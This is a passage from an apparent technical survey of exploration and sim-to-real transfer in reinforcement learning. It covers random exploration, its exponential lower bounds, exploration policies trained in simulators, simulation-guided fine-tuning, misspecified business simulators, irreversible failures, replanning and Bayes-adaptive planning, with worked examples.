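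Suppose the simulator-optimal action is wrong at K of the H states. The agent follows the simulator-optimal policy but takes a uniformly random action with probability ζ. At each of the H − K states where the policy is right, the agent acts correctly if it follows the policy or if its random action happens to be the right one, which has probability 1 − ζ + ζ/A. At each of the K other states, only a random action can be right, with probability ζ/A. The chance of success per attempt is therefore

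(1 − ζ + ζ/A)^(H − K) × (ζ/A)^K.

To find the best ζ, let x = ζ(1 − 1/A), the chance that the agent departs from the policy at a given step. The expression becomes (1 − x)^(H − K) × [x/(A − 1)]^K. Setting the derivative of its logarithm to zero gives K/x = (H − K)/(1 − x), so x = K/H and

ζ = (K/H) × A/(A − 1).

The agent should therefore depart from the policy exactly as often as the policy is wrong. If the policy is wrong in more than a fraction 1 − 1/A of states, the formula exceeds 1 and the best choice is ζ = 1. The table shows the results for H = 100 and A = 4.

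| Wrong states, K | Best ζ | Average attempts until success |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.013 | 811 |
| 2 | 0.027 | 163,000 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 19 million |
| 5 | 0.067 | 1.0 × 10^11 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 8 × 10^18 |

With five wrong states, the simulator-trained agent has the same 5% error rate as the slipping agent, but it needs about 10^11 attempts even with the best ζ, while the slipping agent needed 169. At the puck task's eight actions a second, 10^11 attempts would take about 40,000 years. The simulator still helps a great deal, since choosing every action at random would take about 10^60 attempts.

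The agent also can't set ζ this well in practice, because it doesn't know K. If it knew that its policy was right everywhere, it would add no random actions at all. Suppose instead that each state has an independent chance ε of being wrong. Averaged over tasks, the chance of the right action at a state is

(1 − ζ)(1 − ε) + ζ/A.

This is a weighted average of 1 − ε, the chance when following the policy, and 1/A, the chance when guessing. Random actions therefore lower the average success rate of a first attempt whenever ε is below 1 − 1/A. With four actions, they help on the first attempt only if the policy is wrong at more than 75% of states. At ε = 0.05 and H = 100, setting ζ = 0.067 cuts first-attempt success from 0.59% to 0.004%.

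Random actions let the agent eventually solve some tasks it would otherwise never solve. With a million attempts at each task, it completes about 11% of them, compared with 0.59% without random actions. In almost all of the solved tasks, the simulator is wrong at no more than two states.

#### Better ways to be random

Uniform random actions ignore the planner's estimate of how likely each action is to be correct. Suppose the planner gives a push from the left a 90% chance of being correct and a push from the right a 10% chance. An agent that always pushes from the left never succeeds in the 10% of tasks that need a push from the right. If it instead pushes from the left 90% of the time, it needs 0.9/0.9 + 0.1/0.1 = 2 attempts on average. The fixed mixture with the lowest average makes each action's probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being correct. In this example,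 the agent would push from the left 75% of the time and need 1.6 attempts on average.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) studies this kind of problem, in which an agent makes repeated attempts at one unknown task. It shows that the best policy is random, and that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for varying its actions, can find it. But even with the best random policy, the average number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the number of decisions. If one attempt contains ten independent decisions like the one above, the policy needs 1.6^10, or about 110, attempts on average. With 80 such decisions, it needs about 2 × 10^16. Randomising also reduces the chance of getting all ten decisions right on the first attempt from 35% to 3%.

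*Temporally-Extended ε-Greedy Exploration* (2020) points out another weakness of ε-greedy exploration: all sequences of exploratory actions of a given length are equally likely, whatever the value of ζ. Yet errors in a simulator often have a common cause. If the simulated friction is too low, the agent may need to push harder for five steps in a row, but ε-greedy exploration chooses each exploratory push independently. The paper proposes letting one random choice last for several steps.

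Suppose the five wrong states in the lock are consecutive and all need the same action. At each step, the agent starts a random deviation with probability 0.01, choosing one of the four actions and repeating it for one to ten steps, with each length equally likely. The chance of making the right correction and no other deviation is about 0.99^95 × 0.01 × ¼ × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000. That is ten million times the chance with independent random actions. But if the wrong states are scattered, the agent needs five separate deviations of the right length, and the method does worse than plain ε-greedy exploration.

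The lock is an extreme case because only one action works at each state. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) used an easier lock, in which two of the four actions at each state let the attempt continue. At H = 20, uniformly random actions then succeed with probability (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. If only one of the four actions worked, the probability would be about one in a trillion.

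### Lower bounds for naive exploration

So far the agent has used its attempts only as chances to succeed by luck. It could also record what happens and work out a better policy at the end. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this doesn't necessarily help. Their proof uses the two-action lock described earlier, in which one wrong prediction near the end makes the simulator-optimal policy wrong from the first step.

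In this construction, an agent that reaches the decisive state near the end chooses between two more actions. One gives a reward of 1 with probability ½ + ε_sim, and the other with probability ½ − ε_sim. The two possible real environments differ only in which action is better. In the simulator, both actions give the reward with probability ½. At any earlier step, the agent can instead leave the lock for a sure reward slightly above ½. Continuing to the end has an expected reward of only ½ in the simulator, so the simulator-optimal policy leaves at once.

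*Proposition 3* concerns an agent that follows this policy, with random actions added, for T attempts. It may then analyse the data in any way it likes before proposing a final policy, but it never changes how it collects them. To reach the decisive state, it has to take the action its policy never recommends H − 1 times in a row, which has probability (ζ/2)^(H − 1). Until it gets there, the two environments produce identical data, so no analysis can tell them apart. The proof shows that unless

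T ≥ (5/6) × (2/ζ)^(H − 1),

the proposed policy loses at least ε_sim/8 on average in one of the two environments. At H = 20, this means about 440,000 attempts if ζ = 1, and 4 × 10^24 if ζ = 0.1. The order of 2^H in the proposition is thus the most favourable case, in which every action is random and the agent makes no use of the simulator's policy.

Under the proposition, the agent can still earn most of the best policy's reward. Leaving at once earns about ½ + ε_sim/2, while the best policy earns ½ + ε_sim. If ε_sim = 0.1, the agent gets 0.55 instead of 0.60. It can't reduce its loss below the order of ε_sim without exponentially many attempts. The agent can fail completely only in a task like the first lock, where a wrong action forfeits the whole reward.

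*Proposition 1* concerns an agent that has no simulator and learns from scratch by ε-greedy exploration. After every attempt, it refits its estimates of each action's long-run score to all the data so far and uses them to choose its next actions. In some environments it still needs on the order of 2^(H/2) attempts, or about 6 × 10^14 at H = 100. Refitting makes no difference until the agent has reached the decisive state. If its initial data make continuing look no better than leaving, it continues with probability at most one half at each step, so its chance of reaching that state is at most (½)^(H − 1) per attempt.

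The smaller exponent does not mean that learning from scratch is faster than starting with the simulator's policy. The bound is weaker because the proof allows for an agent that, after reaching the decisive state once, returns to it on every later attempt. Reaching that state for the first time can still take on the order of 2^H attempts.

Both propositions apply only to exploration by random deviations. An agent can avoid needing exponentially many attempts if it uses the same simulator to practise reaching distant states instead of trying to complete the task.

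Wagenmaker and colleagues also found that exploring with the simulator-optimal policy failed in a more realistic task. They trained a simulated robot to touch a hanging ball with the tip of a chopstick, then moved the policy to a second simulator with different limits on the robot's movements and a different control frequency. The learner in the second simulator received a reward only for touching the ball. The transferred policy never touched it, so its data contained no rewards to learn from.

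### When random deviations are enough

Despite these results, ε-greedy exploration and similar methods are popular and often work. Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. A learning agent only has to find a policy better than its current one, switch to it and repeat, rather than stumble on the best policy. The difficulty therefore depends less on the length of the task than on how many deviations the agent needs before it sees an improvement.

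Dann and colleagues measure this with the *myopic exploration gap*. A policy's gap is the largest value, over all possible improvements to the policy, of the gain in value divided by √c. Here c is the largest ratio between how often the current or improved policy takes an action in a state and how often the exploring agent does. The number of attempts the agent spends on poor policies grows at most like 1/gap², and in some environments it can't grow more slowly. If an improvement requires m specific random actions in a row, c can be as large as (A/ζ)^m, where A is the number of actions and ζ is the probability of acting randomly.

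In one of their examples, the shortest route to the goal on a grid takes 13 moves, and there is no time for a detour. With four possible moves and ζ = 0.1, A/ζ is 40. If the only reward is at the goal, c can reach 40^13, or about 7 × 10^20. If every second square along the route also has a small reward, the agent needs at most two deviations to reach the next one, and c falls to about 40², or 1,600. The agent learns to collect each reward in turn until it reaches the goal.

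Frequent rewards can also mislead the agent. When Dann and colleagues place small rewards along a path to the wrong corner, the agent learns to follow that path and then needs exponentially many attempts to discover the goal. Exploration is much easier in tasks where actions don't affect the next state, such as choosing an advertisement for each of a series of unrelated visitors, because a single deviation is enough to test an alternative. For these tasks, c is at most A/ζ, or 40 in this case, however many visitors there are.

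These advantages depend on the agent learning between attempts. Suppose the 100-state lock gave a small reward for every correct step. A learning agent could keep each correction as it found it. An agent that only repeats the simulator-optimal policy with random actions mixed in would have to make all five corrections in the same attempt, which would take about 10^11 attempts.

Many standard benchmarks are far easier than the lock. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) examined 155 deterministic environments. In many of them, the action that scores best when all later actions are random is also the best action when all later play is optimal, so an agent can find it by trying each action and averaging the scores of some random continuations. In other environments, the agent first has to search all possible sequences of a few actions. The length of these sequences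 is roughly what the paper calls the effective horizon, which differs from the 1/(1 − γ) used earlier. The data this kind of simple algorithm needs grow exponentially with the effective horizon instead of the full horizon.

*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extended the idea to environments with randomness, using an algorithm called SQIRL that explores at random. SQIRL did as well as two widely used learning algorithms, PPO and DQN, 85% of the time when both found the best policy, and it never succeeded when both failed. On the 100-state lock, random continuations after a correct first action reach the reward with probability only (¼)^99, so they are almost useless and the effective horizon is close to the full 100 steps.

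## What exploration that learns recovers

On the lock with 100 states, four actions and five errors in the simulator-optimal policy, an agent that deviates at random and learns nothing from its failures needs about 10^11 attempts to succeed. For an agent that does learn, the number of attempts depends mainly on how precisely it can tell where each attempt went wrong.

### Finding the wrong step

If the agent sees the step at which it failed, it can keep the rest of its policy and try a different action at that step on the next attempt. One of the three remaining actions is right, so the agent fails one, two or three times at each wrong state, or twice on average. With five wrong states, it fails ten times on average and fifteen at most, so it first succeeds on about the 11th attempt on average and by the 16th at the latest.

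In general, with K wrong states and A actions, the agent needs 1 + KA/2 attempts on average. Since K is about εH, this number grows only linearly with the horizon. At ε = 0.05 and H = 1,000, the agent needs about 101 attempts, although its chance of succeeding on the first is about 5 × 10^−23.

If the lock instead accepts all 100 actions and only then shows whether the whole sequence was right, the agent has to guess which five states are wrong and what to do at each. There are about 75 million ways to choose the states and 3^5 = 243 ways to change the actions, for about 1.8 × 10^10 combinations in total. An agent that never repeats a failed combination tries about half of them on average, which would take 3,600 years at eight actions a second. Remembering failed combinations is only about 11 times faster than deviating at random. Seeing where each attempt failed is about 800 million times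 faster still.

Knowing roughly where the agent failed is almost as useful as knowing the exact step. If the agent learns only which block of ten steps it failed in, and the five errors lie in different blocks, it has 30 possible corrections to try in each block and needs about 79 attempts on average.

Good feedback also makes the simulator less important. An agent that sees where it fails can work out the whole lock in about 151 attempts without a simulator, and having one reduces that number by a factor of 14. Without that feedback, the simulator reduces the number of attempts by a factor of about 10^50. In both cases the agent must be able to start again after a failure, because it can use the location of an error only on a later attempt.

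### Practising exploration in the simulator

Some errors produce no visible failure. In the two-action lock described earlier, the policy that is optimal in the simulator leaves at once and collects the reward the simulator predicted, so the error goes unnoticed unless the agent reaches the decisive state near the end.

Wagenmaker and colleagues propose using the simulator to learn how to reach such states. For each step h, the agent trains a set of policies in the simulator that together reach as wide a variety of states and actions as possible at that step. On the real system, it repeatedly picks a step h, follows one of the policies for that step until h, and then acts at random. The agent uses half of its real attempts to collect data this way. It then estimates the score of every action by least-squares regression, working backwards from the last step to the first, and derives a new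 policy from the scores. It uses the other half to compare the new policy with the simulator-optimal one and keeps whichever earns more reward.

This can work even when the simulator gives the wrong task policy, because reaching a state requires less accuracy than choosing the best plan. Over H steps, transition error changes the probability of reaching any set of states by at most Hε_sim. Suppose an exploration policy reaches a region of the table in 30% of simulated attempts. With H = 80 and ε_sim = 0.001, it reaches that region in at least 22% of real attempts, so the agent needs slightly more attempts to collect the same data. The same error can easily make the worse of two similar plans look better, as with the firm and gentle pushes.

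The random actions after step h are also necessary. Wagenmaker and colleagues give an example with four actions, three of which have identical effects in the simulator. An exploration policy that tries only one of those three still covers every effect that occurs in the simulator. In reality, one of the two actions it never tries is slightly better, and its data can't show which. Random actions fill such gaps, and they only have to do so over short distances. The proof shows that the exploration policies bring the agent close to every relevant state, within a number of steps that grows only logarithmically. With four actions, it takes only 64 attempts on average to hit a particular sequence of three actions at random.

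#### The theorem

The guarantee, *Theorem 1*, covers *low-rank* environments, in which each transition probability is the inner product of two lists of d numbers, one describing the current state and action and the other the next state. Any environment with finitely many states and actions has this form, but d may be large. The theorem requires

ε_sim ≤ λ/(64dHA³),

where λ measures how evenly the best exploration policies can cover the simulator. If this holds, the method finds a policy within η of the best real one, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

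T ≥ c × (d²H^16/η^8) × log(HN/δ)

real attempts. Here N is the number of candidate score functions and c is a constant. The condition on ε_sim doesn't involve η, so a simulator that meets it can help the agent get as close to the best policy as it likes.

The bound is polynomial in H, whereas random deviations can need exponentially many attempts. But for H = 80 and η = 0.1, H^16/η^8 is about 3 × 10^38, while 2^80 is about 10^24. Even without the bound's other factors, the polynomial is smaller than 2^H at this η only for tasks of more than about 140 steps. Since the bound is an upper limit, the method may need far fewer attempts in practice.

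The condition on the simulator is just as demanding. For the two-action lock, it is ε_sim ≤ 1/(8192H), or about one part in a million at H = 100. It also implies that direct transfer is already close to optimal. With a final reward, direct transfer loses at most 2Hε_sim, which the condition keeps below 0.4% of the reward because λ can't exceed 1/d. The theorem therefore shows how to remove a small remaining loss efficiently. It doesn't cover tasks where the simulator-optimal policy fails completely, and the evidence that exploration can help with those comes from experiments.

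#### The experiments

Wagenmaker and colleagues first tried the method on a lock with ε_sim = ½, far outside the range the theorem covers. The simulator was wrong only about the last transition, so a policy trained to stay in the lock also reached the decisive state in reality. The method quickly found the best policy. Random exploration from scratch and direct transfer with random actions both failed throughout the experiment.

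In the puck task, they spent about three hours training 15 exploration policies in the simulator. They replaced the theorem's measure of coverage with a simpler one. A second network predicted which policy had produced a given state, and each policy received a bonus for being recognisable, on top of the task reward. The arm then practised on the real table for about 90 minutes. In the comparison runs, it started from the same simulator-optimal policy and used the same learning algorithm, but collected data with its current policy. The arm solved the task in all six runs with the exploration policies and in none of the six without them. Six runs each is a small sample, but if the two methods were equally good, a result this lopsided would occur only about once in 460 times. The exploration policies pushed the puck more often, so the learner had more relevant data.

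On the simulated robot with the chopstick, the exploration policies weren't accurate, but with some random actions added they occasionally touched the ball, which the transferred task policy never did. Those contacts were enough for the learner to solve the task. A learner that started from scratch, with no simulator, made slow progress. The transferred policy, though optimal in the simulator, therefore produced worse data than the learner that started from scratch, presumably because it repeated the same near miss. Exploration policies trained only to differ from one another did worse than those trained for both variety and the task, so the simulator's information about the task still helped.

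In a simulated hammering task, Wagenmaker and colleagues moved the nail and changed its stiffness well beyond the range used in training. Direct transfer with further practice learned, but more slowly than exploration-policy transfer, and it reached a much lower final success rate.

### Keeping the simulator's sense of direction

Often a simulator is right about which states are worth reaching but wrong about how to reach them. For example, a floor plan shows which rooms lead to the exit, but not what they look like through a robot's camera or how often its wheels slip. *Provably Sample-Efficient RL with Side Information about Latent Dynamics* (Liu, Misra and colleagues, 2022) analyses this case. The simulator is a deterministic map, while in reality some other action replaces the chosen one with probability below one half. The robot uses the map to plan a route that allows for the worst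 possible slips, then learns to recognise the places along it. The number of real attempts it needs is polynomial in the horizon and doesn't depend on the number of states, because the robot never has to learn about the rest of the building. The guarantee compares the robot with the best policy for worst-case slips, which may be more cautious than necessary.

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2025), in *Rapidly Adapting Policies to the Real World via Simulation-Guided Fine-Tuning*, apply a similar idea to robot arms. Training in the simulator produces a value function, V_sim, which estimates the total future reward from each state. During real practice, the arm receives a modified reward for moving from state s to state s′:

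r(s) + γV_sim(s′) − V_sim(s).

The extra terms reward the arm immediately for reaching a state that the simulator rates more highly. When the discounted rewards are summed over k steps, the intermediate ratings cancel, leaving the real rewards, the rating of the final state and a constant that depends only on the starting state. The arm learns to maximise this sum for a small k. In effect, it uses the simulator's ratings to decide which states to aim for and learns the next few actions from a little real practice. Any world model learned from the real data also needs to predict only k steps ahead, which limits the drift described earlier.

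Yin and colleagues tested the method on hammering a nail, inserting a table leg, and pushing a puck, a towel and a soft ball. They simulated the towel and the ball as pucks, so no simulator setting could have matched the real objects. Policies transferred without real practice, including those from six methods designed to cope with simulator error, did poorly on all five tasks. With the modified reward, the arm reached 100% success at hammering and pushing within an hour of practice and 70% at insertion within two hours. The method needed as little as a tenth of the real data that ordinary fine-tuning did, and fine-tuning often made the policy much worse before improving it. Modifying the reward while keeping the full horizon also did worse, so the short horizon was an important part of the method. Yin and colleagues report that every method they tried took a lot of tuning on the real robot.

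Their theory explains when a short horizon is safe. V_sim is *improvable* if, in every real state, some action makes at least as much progress as V_sim predicts. For example, if the simulator omits a pendulum's friction, the simulated torque is wrong, possibly by a lot, but the motor can add enough torque to cancel the friction and produce the simulated motion. When V_sim is improvable and the agent plans with the true dynamics, its loss is at most of order γ^k × v for small k, where v is the largest error in V_sim. The earlier bound, which does not assume improvability, is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ^k), or about 25 for γ = 0.99 and k = 4.

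However, a loss of order v can remain because the agent relies on the simulator's ratings beyond the next k steps. On the two-action lock, an agent that follows V_sim still leaves immediately every time. Exploration-policy transfer is designed for this case, but a robot arm that only has to learn how hard to push a puck toward a known target gains little from visiting varied states. In simulated tests by Yin and colleagues, the choice of k hardly mattered for a walking robot but mattered a lot for putting a peg into a hole, where small errors in the ratings do more harm.

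### Changes that the current policy never reveals

Robot experiments usually separate practice from use, but a business that relies on a simulator has to learn while it operates, and every experiment costs money. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues, 2026) studies an operator with many similar units, such as shops or vending machines. The operator's simulator was accurate when it was calibrated, but conditions may have changed since then.

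The operator has four strategies. It can follow the simulator-optimal policy without updating the simulator. It can adapt passively, recalibrating the simulator on data from whatever policy it is running. It can explore, trying other actions on any unit at any time. Or it can experiment, trying other actions at random on a sample of units for a period fixed in advance. Parikh and colleagues describe these as settings of a single budget, which limits how much value, as calculated in the simulator, the operator may give up by departing from the current policy. The budget is zero for the first two strategies, which never depart from that policy, finite for experiments and unlimited for exploration.

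Passive adaptation cannot distinguish between worlds that differ only in the results of actions the operator never takes. As with the two versions of the lock, such worlds produce identical data, however long the operator waits. For example, if a shop orders ten units and sells all ten, it learns that demand was at least ten, but not whether it would have sold fifteen.

The loss from such a change can grow with the square of the horizon. Suppose a farmer has two fields and plants one each year. The first earns 100 a year. The second would earn 90 at the start, and the figure rises by 1 for every year it lies fallow. The simulator, calibrated at the start, recommends the first field, and the first field keeps earning 100 as predicted, so recalibration changes nothing. Over 50 years, the best plan is to switch after 30, which earns an extra 20 in each of the remaining 20 years, or 400 in all.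 Over 100 years, the best plan is to switch after 55 and earn an extra 45 for 45 years, or 2,025. Parikh and colleagues prove the general formula. If the gap between the two actions starts at Δ₀ and shrinks by D per period, the loss over periods 0 to T is at least

D × [(T + 1 − Δ₀/D)/2]² − D/4.

The loss grows quadratically because the untried action keeps improving. If the action improved by a fixed amount and then stayed the same, the loss would grow only linearly with the horizon.

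Passive adaptation can still succeed if the operator knows how the actions are related. Suppose demand at each machine is low, medium or high, and the operator knows how every order size performs at each level. Sales from small orders then give some information about the share of machines with high demand, and so about how larger orders would perform. The shares of machines at the three levels add up to one, so two independent measurements determine all three. Fewer are enough when every combination of shares that fits the data leads to the same orders.

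#### The price of detection

Where the data reveal nothing about a change, the operator has to depart from the current policy to learn more. If nothing has changed, that policy is still the best one, so each departure loses at least p. Parikh and colleagues prove that the chance of detecting a real change minus the chance of a false alarm is at most the probability that the operator departs at least once. A test that detects 90% of changes with 5% false alarms therefore requires a departure with probability at least 0.85, and loses at least 0.85p on average when nothing has changed. Limiting the average loss to C at each of n reviews caps the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates at nC/p. With p = 10, C = 1 and five reviews, the difference is at most 50 percentage points, however the operator analyses the data.

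Parikh and colleagues simulated 999 vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days, with six possible order sizes. When unsold stock stayed saleable for four more days, mistakes did little harm and learning hardly mattered. No strategy beat the simulator-optimal policy by more than 1% if demand changed in two zones, or by more than about 4% if it changed everywhere. The table shows the gain or loss in value relative to that policy when unsold stock lasts only one more day, so mistakes do more harm. The first two columns are medians over five speeds of change, in worlds where the corner-zone change is entirely a rise in demand that the current orders don't directly show.

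| Strategy | Two zones change | All zones change | Nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive adaptation | +16% | +51% | +1% |
| Exploration, upper confidence bound | −5% | +35% | −26% |
| Exploration, Thompson sampling | −42% | +50% | −95% |
| Experiments every 28 days | +11% | +72% | −1% |

The *upper confidence bound* method favours actions it has little data on, while *Thompson sampling* draws a random plausible model and acts on it. Both did well when demand changed everywhere and lost heavily when nothing had changed. Passive adaptation did surprisingly well because it used the known relation between order sizes. The data from existing orders didn't fully determine the shares of low, medium and high demand, but the remaining possibilities still led to the right orders.

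Experiments were most valuable when demand changed everywhere at a moderate speed, so that passive adaptation lagged behind. Of the 25 worlds with widespread change and expensive mistakes, an experimenting strategy did best in 16 and Thompson sampling in eight. Where nothing had changed, experiments reduced value by about 2% compared with passive adaptation at most speeds, close to the 1.4% to 1.8% that the simulator had predicted. In a smaller fleet of 27 machines, experiments lost nearly all their advantage when the change reversed every 256 days.

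The simulator was less useful for choosing experiments than for estimating their cost. When demand changed everywhere, experiments drawn at random from the same list did as well as those the simulator ranked highest, as one would expect from a simulator that is wrong about untried actions. Its cost estimates did help the operator avoid tests when nothing had changed. All of these figures come from one simulated business, and the exploring strategies ran with only one setting each, so better tuning might reduce their losses.

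### When a failure is final

The learning agent on the lock fails ten times on average before it succeeds. The puck-pushing arm had 90 minutes of practice, enough for hundreds of attempts, and somebody could put the puck back when it fell off the table. If the first failure is final, neither can learn from it, and the agent on the lock is back to a 0.59% chance of success at ε = 0.05 and H = 100, however good it is at learning.

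Between these extremes, each failure may have some chance q of being final, as when a robot sometimes breaks in a fall. At each wrong state the learning agent fails one, two or three times with equal probability, so its chance of getting past five wrong states is

[((1 − q) + (1 − q)² + (1 − q)³)/3]^5.

This is 90% for q = 0.01, 36% for q = 0.1 and 0.2% for q = 0.5. The chance of success again falls exponentially with the horizon, because longer tasks contain more wrong states. For small q it is roughly e^(−2qεH), compared with e^(−εH) for an agent that gets only one attempt, so learning in effect multiplies the error rate by 2q. This reduces the effective error rate fiftyfold when one failure in a hundred is final, but learning helps very little when most failures are final.

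An operator can also run out of money before it profits from what it learns, even if exploring would have raised total profit over 1,024 days. Parikh and colleagues gave each strategy a starting balance of thirty days' average profit, charged it a daily fee, and declared it bankrupt after ten consecutive days with a negative balance. When demand changed at only a few machines, the exploring strategies went bankrupt most often and passive adaptation least often.

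Some ways of learning become dangerous under these conditions. In the procedure for always-optimistic simulators, described earlier, the agent learns that a shortcut doesn't exist by trying to take it, so if the simulator has left out a hole, the agent falls in. Exploration policies also steer the agent toward unusual states, which may include states it can't return from.

When no second attempt is possible, the agent can benefit only from information it obtains before the fatal step. A robot can nudge the puck in the middle of the table to measure the friction before pushing it near the edge, and an agent that updates its beliefs during a run can use whatever it observes on the way. An operator with many similar units, unlike an operator with only one, can also risk losing a few to learn about the rest. If a test destroys one vending machine in a thousand, the operator can apply the result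 to the other 999, provided they respond to orders in the same way.

The benefit of a harmless test depends on the share of errors it catches. At ε = 0.05 and H = 100, a test that catches 90% of wrong actions before the agent commits to them raises the chance of success on the only attempt from 0.59% to 61%, and one that catches 99% raises it to 95%. Steps that the agent can't test in advance keep their original risk, so if there are ten of them among the 100, the chance of success can't exceed 0.95^10, or 60%, even if the agent tests the other 90 perfectly.

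## What updating beliefs during a run recovers

An agent with only one attempt can still learn from it if the evidence arrives before the fatal step, but what it gains depends on how it uses its observations. An agent that executes a fixed list of actions ignores them. One that replans uses them to locate the puck, then plans again with the same simulator. An agent that updates its beliefs also uses them to revise the simulator.

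### What replanning fixes

Suppose a robot arm must move a puck 30 cm in ten pushes. The real table has more friction than the simulated one, so each push moves the puck only 90% as far as planned, and random variation adds an error of about 0.5 cm per push. If the arm plans ten 3 cm pushes and makes them without checking the puck's position, it stops 3 cm short on average, with a random error of about 1.6 cm. If it instead checks the position after every push and divides the remaining distance by the number of pushes left, it stops only 0.4 cm short on average, with a random error of about 0.5 cm. Each new plan starts from the puck's real position, so later pushes correct most of the earlier error.

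Other mistakes remain however often the system replans. Suppose a learned model always predicts that the puck will end up 2 cm further right than it really does, whatever the arm does. The planner chooses the push that puts the predicted puck on the target, and the real puck stops 2 cm to the left. When the system replans from there, the model predicts that doing nothing will leave the puck on the target, so the arm stops. *What Test-Time Training Corrects in Latent World Models?* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a shifted goal. If every prediction is off by b, a planner aiming at g steers the real system towards g − b.

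An arm that replans at every step can at best match the simulator-optimal policy, which already chooses each action from the current state. The action error rate ε includes only the mistakes that remain even with this feedback. So under the simple formula's assumptions, replanning can't raise the chance of success above (1 − ε)^H.

In experiments, replanning has helped much more in some tasks than in others. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, ran released world models with and without replanning. With one of them, replanning raised success from 77% to 91% in a maze and from 74% to 88% in a task with a wall, but only from 67% to 68% in Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. These planners score a plan by how close its predicted final image is to an image of the goal. Scoring plans by their real final images removed about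 90% of the loss from ranking them badly in the maze, but only about 9% in Push-T. The loss in Push-T therefore came mostly from the scoring method, which replanning uses again each time. In *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026), two further rounds of planning similarly cut failures from 179 to 33 of 600 in the maze and wall tasks, but only from 23 to 19 of 150 in Push-T.

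Replanning also helps when the first search was poor. When Zhang and Li used a much smaller search in Push-T, replanning raised success from 13% to 36%. But it can't make up for a planning horizon that is too short. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) tested robot-arm tasks in which the goal lay well beyond a five-step rollout. Replanning raised success from 23% to 30%, while extending the rollout to the goal raised it to 47%. Even when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which predicts perfectly, success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. A planner that measures only distance to the target can reject a good detour because it first leads away from the target.

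Replanning can do harm when the objective is flawed. In *LePlanner* (2026), a controller that executed its whole plan succeeded in 88% of Push-T episodes, while one that replanned after every block of actions succeeded in 52%. The cause was an objective that scored the state at one fixed time, presumably because each new plan postponed reaching the goal. Replanning also does not always make small errors shrink. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) injected errors into robot runs and found that errors that grew without replanning rarely shrank with it.

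### Making the belief part of the state

To revise the simulator, the agent needs alternatives to it. Let each candidate model m give its own transition probabilities P_m, and let the belief b(m) be the probability that m is the true one. After taking action a in state s and arriving in s′, the agent applies Bayes' rule:

b′(m) = b(m) × P_m(s′ | s, a) / Σ_n b(n) × P_n(s′ | s, a).

Candidates that gave the observed result a high probability gain weight, and the others lose it.

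A *Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process* combines the physical state and the belief into one state. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the term "hyperstate" for the pair and attributes the formulation to Duff (2002). The chance of moving to s′ is the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by the belief, and the belief then changes by the formula above. Although the agent doesn't know which candidate is true, it knows exactly how its belief will respond to each possible observation, so it can plan in this larger process as in any other Markov decision process.

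The optimal policy in this process will use time to gather information when doing so raises the overall chance of success. Suppose a table is equally likely to be rough or slippery. A hard push succeeds 90% of the time on a rough table and never on a slippery one, and a gentle push does the reverse. An arm that commits to one push at once succeeds 45% of the time. A nudge in the middle of the table reveals the surface but takes time that lowers the chance of success by 5 percentage points, so an arm that nudges first succeeds 85% of the time. Planning must include the belief to select the nudge. Planning in each candidate separately would never select it, because the friction is already known in each one and the nudge only wastes time.

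A longer task can justify spending more time on tests. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver who brakes a few times to find out how slippery a racetrack is. If the tests take ten seconds and the knowledge saves half a second per lap, the driver saves time overall in races of more than 20 laps. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that the optimal policy also ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect later rewards. For example, an arm doesn't need to measure the friction in a corner that the puck will never cross.

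Even this policy usually collects less reward than one planned with the true model from the start, because it needs some steps to learn. It is also very hard to compute. With four actions and two possible outcomes for each, ten steps can produce 8^10 histories, or about a billion, each with its own belief. Most of the planning methods in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, are therefore approximations.

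### Learning before the fatal step

Suppose an agent gives the true model a probability of 10% and a rival 90%, so the odds are 1 to 9. Each step brings evidence that favours the true model by 2 to 1, so the odds double. After t steps they are 2^t to 9, and the belief in the true model is

2^t / (2^t + 9).

The agent must also survive long enough to collect the evidence. Suppose each step spent learning carries a risk ε of a fatal error, whichever model is true.

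| Steps | Odds | Belief in the true model | Survival, ε = 0.01 | Survival, ε = 0.05 | Survival, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 96% | 81% | 41% |
| 7 | 128 to 9 | 93% | 93% | 70% | 21% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 9 | 99% | 90% | 60% | 11% |

If the agent then commits to the model it now favours, and committing to the wrong one is fatal, its chance of success on this evidence is its belief in that model multiplied by its chance of surviving until it commits. At ε = 0.05, this is 52% after four steps, 65% after seven and 59% after ten. Beyond seven steps, the added risk of waiting outweighs the gain in certainty. At ε = 0.2, the best time to commit is after four steps, when the chance of success is 26%.

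Real evidence is less regular, and some of it favors the wrong model. An outcome with probability 2/3 under the true model and 1/3 under the rival doubles the odds in favor of the true model when it occurs and halves them when it doesn't. The net gain averages one doubling every three steps, so the belief takes 21 steps on average to reach 93%. At ε = 0.05, only about 40% of attempts last until the belief reaches that level.

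Still, the gain over direct transfer can be large. With a 5% risk of failure at each of 100 steps, an agent succeeds 0.59% of the time. If it faces that risk for only the first seven steps, and then acts on the true model without error, it succeeds 70% of the time. This chance is the same for a run of 1,000 steps as for one of 100.

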